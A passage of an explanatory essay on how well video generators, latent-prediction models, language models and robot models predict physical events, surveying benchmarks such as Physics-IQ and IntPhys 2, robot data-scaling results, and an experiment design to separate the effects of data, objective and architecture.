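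A good-looking video is also weak evidence of physical knowledge if the prompt describes what should happen. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) observes that an apple in a video may fall because the model has learned about gravity or because the prompt mentioned falling. Goals can also distort the physics. In one video from *VGI-Bench* (2026), someone tilts a laptop, but the cup lying on the laptop's lid stays where it is.

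*Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) breaks each prompt into questions about the finished video, and scores separately whether the right objects appear and whether they obey physics. Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1 on objects, but only 0.69 and 0.68 on physics. A language model grades the videos, and its physics scores agree only moderately with people's, so the gap is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

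### Comparing a prediction with a real experiment

Physics-IQ avoids most of this difficulty by comparing generated videos with recordings of real events. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* It uses 66 experiments with things like falling dominoes, liquids, mirrors and magnets. The team filmed two runs of each experiment from three angles. A model receives a description of the set-up and either the first three seconds of video or only the last frame of those three seconds, and has to generate the next five seconds.

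Even two runs of the same experiment differ a little, so the repeated recordings set the standard for the model's video. The score measures where things move, when, how much, and how closely the pixels match. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) revises the score so that each measure roughly compares the model's match to the real video with the match between the two real recordings. For example, if the moving areas in the generated video overlap with those in the real one by 30%, and those in the two real recordings overlap by 60%, the model gets 0.5 for that measure. Each measure is capped at 1, and the score is the average of all four. A perfect score therefore means that the generated video matches the original recording as well as a repeat of the experiment does. There is no human baseline, since people can't draw five seconds of video.

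Rädsch and colleagues found that 69 of the original test's 198 videos had unclear or false descriptions, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. Correcting these problems and the scoring changed the ranking of the six video generators they tested. One fell from fourth place to last, and Sora 2 rose from last to fifth. Small differences between models on the original test are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

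The large differences are still informative. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports what were then the best results on the original test. Its largest model scored 43.8 when it started from a single frame and 59.7 when it started from three seconds of video. The difference makes sense, because a single frame doesn't show how fast a ball is moving. The score with three seconds of video rose to 63.4 when the team generated several videos and used a latent-prediction model to choose the most plausible. LeCun's approach can thus improve the results of the kind of model he criticises.

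### Surprise

Developmental psychologists can't ask a baby for a prediction, so they measure how long it looks. Infants look longer at events that break physical laws, for example when a toy goes behind a screen and is gone when the screen is removed. Researchers call this method violation of expectation. The version for models works like this:

1. The model watches two nearly identical videos, one of a possible event and one of an impossible event.
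2. At each moment it predicts what comes next, and a program measures the difference between the prediction and the video. This error is the model's surprise.
3. The model passes if the impossible video produces more surprise. Guessing gives 50%.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built such pairs in *IntPhys 2* around four principles that children grasp early: objects continue to exist when out of sight, don't change their properties by themselves, move along unbroken paths, and don't pass through each other. People were almost perfect, but most models performed at chance in these fairly complex scenes.

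Latent prediction has done better on other tests of this kind. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) cites a study in which JEPA-type video models learned some intuitive physics, while models that generate pixels and language models that take video scored close to chance. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel is the wrong goal. But researchers at Meta developed both V-JEPA and IntPhys 2, so independent results would help.

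A model may also show more total surprise at the impossible video for the wrong reason, such as slightly more flicker in the lighting, without noticing the missing toy. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) therefore marks where and when each violation becomes visible and counts only the surprise at that place and time. For models that answer questions in words, researchers ask the same question about two similar videos with opposite answers and give credit only if the model gets both right, as *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random then scores 25% on average, and one that always gives the same answer scores zero.

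The results are hard to compare because each kind of model usually takes a different test:

| Test | Kind of model | Result | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-IQ, from one frame | Video generator (Cosmos 3) | 43.8 | 100 for a repeat of the experiment |
| Physics-IQ, from three seconds | Video generator (Cosmos 3) | 59.7 | 100 |
| Physics-IQ, best of several videos | Generator with a latent-prediction judge | 63.4 | 100 |
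| Earlier tests of surprise | Latent prediction (JEPA) | Above chance | – |
| Earlier tests of surprise | Pixel generators and language models | Near chance | – |
| IntPhys 2 (2025) | Most models tested | About 50% | People near 100% |

A latent-prediction model can't take Physics-IQ by itself because it doesn't produce pictures. *Predicting Sight and Sound* introduces a test that scores all these kinds of model on the same pairs of videos. In each pair, the sound fits the event in only one of the videos.

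### Language models and physics

Language-based models usually describe what will happen instead of showing it. On Epoch AI's *VPCT*, they must predict which bucket a ball will fall into from a drawing of the ball above several ramps. Three volunteers got all 100 problems right.

Estimating quantities is harder for models than predicting outcomes. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numerical answers about the motion in more than 3,300 video problems, and found that they often give plausible answers from general knowledge instead of measuring what the video shows. For example, a model that has learned how fast cars usually drive can make a decent guess about a car's speed while barely using the video. Such guesses will be worst when something unusual happens, which is when predictions matter most.

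Larger models have not reliably done better either. In *Principia* (2026), which tests models on relationships such as how mass affects a collision, the larger models in the Gemini and Qwen families scored slightly lower than the smaller ones. Models within one product family span a limited range of sizes, so this is only weak evidence about what a much larger increase in scale would do.

Language models can also predict physics by writing a simulation and running it. *MPMWorlds* (2026) had models watch soft objects and fluids in motion and predict how they would continue. Models that wrote code generally did better than video generators, especially over long periods, when objects in the generated videos sometimes faded and vanished. The video generators were better at placing objects roughly where they belonged. A simulator applies the same law at every step, however long it runs. But the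 model first has to choose the right law and estimate the masses and speeds from the video, and QuantiPhy suggests that models are weak at making such estimates.

### Robots in new places

Robots are a stricter test of physical prediction, because a wrong prediction leads to a failed grasp. Most robot models of 2025 and 2026 are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements without predicting how the scene will change. They learn largely by imitating recorded demonstrations.

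Lin and colleagues found in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) that a robot's performance in new places and with new objects improved as a power law in the number of training places and objects. When those numbers were fixed, performance followed no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. Recording a few demonstrations in each of many kitchens should therefore help a robot more than recording many in one kitchen.

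Lin and colleagues predict that scoring 0.99 out of 1 at arranging a computer mouse in new surroundings would take 1,191 pairs of places and objects. That is feasible for a single skill but less so for the hundreds a household robot needs, unless what it learns for one skill helps with others. The prediction rests on only six data points, and the formula assumes that errors can shrink to zero.

Learning to handle more situations doesn't make a robot's movements more accurate, either. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats the range of situations a robot can handle and the accuracy of its movements as largely separate goals. A robot may recognise every kind of plug and still be unable to push one into a socket, because that skill depends on data about fine movements.

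Developers have nevertheless scaled up quickly. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses more than 100,000 hours of recorded real-world movements, compared with 62 hours for V-JEPA 2's robot planner. By LeCun's count of a child's waking hours, 100,000 hours is about 25 years. Xiaomi's developers acknowledge that recordings from real robots often cover only a narrow range of places and tasks. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a robot model with 552 billion parameters, compared with 3 billion for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 from the same year.

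Success rates on unfamiliar objects are more useful than measures of effort or phrases like "generalist robot" in product announcements, which don't show how often a robot succeeds in a home it has never entered. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot with additional pretraining succeeded in 90% of trials both at taking an unfamiliar object out of a pot and at putting one in a cup. Without that pretraining, the rates were 73% and 65%. Even 90% is too low for a long job in which every step must succeed the first time.

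Cameras also miss some of the information a robot needs. Kang and colleagues found that their models could not predict whether a ball would fit through a gap when their sizes differed by about one pixel. A cup's weight and slipperiness may not show up on camera at all, so the robot has to touch the cup to measure them. A model can learn what cups usually weigh from more video, but not whether a particular cup is full.

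### Architecture, objective or data

The failures outside the training range could come from the data, what the model learns to predict, or the network itself. The evidence is most direct for the data, because Kang and Lin both got better results by adding variety. But those improvements were on new combinations and new places, and neither study shows that more variety teaches a model to predict the path of a ball that moves faster than any it has seen.

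Liu's orbit results suggest a problem with the training objective. Training for the lowest prediction error favoured fitting ellipses over computing forces, although the data was also at fault because it included no situation where ellipses fail. Models that predict latent representations do better on tests of surprise, which also suggests that the objective matters. But different kinds of models often differ in size and training data too, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

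Several experiments show that design matters when the data stay the same. Video generators usually compress groups of neighbouring frames before they process them. *The Latent Clock* (2026) varied the size of these groups in small models trained on collisions:

| Frames per group | Collisions the model got wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 8 | 66% |

At 30 frames a second, eight frames last about a quarter of a second, much longer than a bounce. Loss of information is not the main cause of the failures, because in a version with 60 frames a second, the compressed video preserved 97.5% of the collisions but the generator still failed on 54% of them. A developer can change how the frames are grouped and keep the Transformer, but this takes more computation.

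The order in which a video model generates frames also affects how well it generalizes. Many models produce all the frames of a clip together. *ViDecide* (2026) compared this with producing one frame after another, on puzzles larger than any in training. Models that generated all frames together solved almost none, while those that worked frame by frame solved 32% to 51%. The frame-by-frame models did generalize beyond their training range, but the test involved the rules of a puzzle rather than the laws of motion.

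A more radical change is to build three-dimensional space into the model. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) presents a simulator that represents a scene as a cloud of small blobs with positions in space. It learned from videos of single objects hitting the ground, yet it produced realistic collisions when the researchers put several objects in the scene. When they removed the ground, its results stayed physically consistent, whereas a version of Cosmos adapted to the same kind of scene often left objects hanging in the air. The built-in knowledge of space helped here, although Sutton's essay warns against designing such knowledge into a model.

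None of this proves that a Transformer can't learn physics. Liu's models, which learned either forces or ellipses depending on their input, were all Transformers. Vafa and colleagues also tested other architectures. Recurrent networks represented the situation more consistently than a Transformer on a simple task of tracking a position along a line, but the Transformer did slightly better on Othello by the same measure. The evidence counts against simply enlarging the usual video model, but it doesn't yet show that developers need to replace the Transformer.

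One experiment could separate the three explanations if it changed one factor at a time and kept compute equal. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) provides a useful starting point. It contains simulated ropes, cloth, sand, water and robot arms, and tests models on values that training left out, such as a different rope length or water level. Researchers would add unfamiliar laws, for instance gravity that pulls sideways, so that nobody could succeed by remembering web videos. They would then train models of several sizes under each of these conditions:

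| What changes | What stays the same | A large improvement outside the range would point to |
|---|---|---|
| More kinds of objects and motion, but not the test values | Network and objective | Data |
| Latent prediction in place of pixels | Network and data | Objective |
| Frame order, length of context or built-in 3D space | Objective and data | Architecture |

The training data would have to support extrapolation. If they show balls only at speeds up to 4, they provide no evidence of what happens at 8. But if they also show blocks, jars and sticks all following the same law at speeds up to 8, that is good evidence that balls will too. A child with a new toy is in a similar position. Tests would also need to cover combinations of changes, because latent prediction might help only when the data are varied enough.

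One ordinary Transformer that extrapolated correctly would refute the claim that the architecture makes this impossible, but a hundred failures might only mean that nobody had found the right data or objective. People should take the same test, with the same sideways gravity and amount of practice. If they also predicted the wrong direction for the fast balls, the models' failure would no longer be evidence that models predict the world differently from us.
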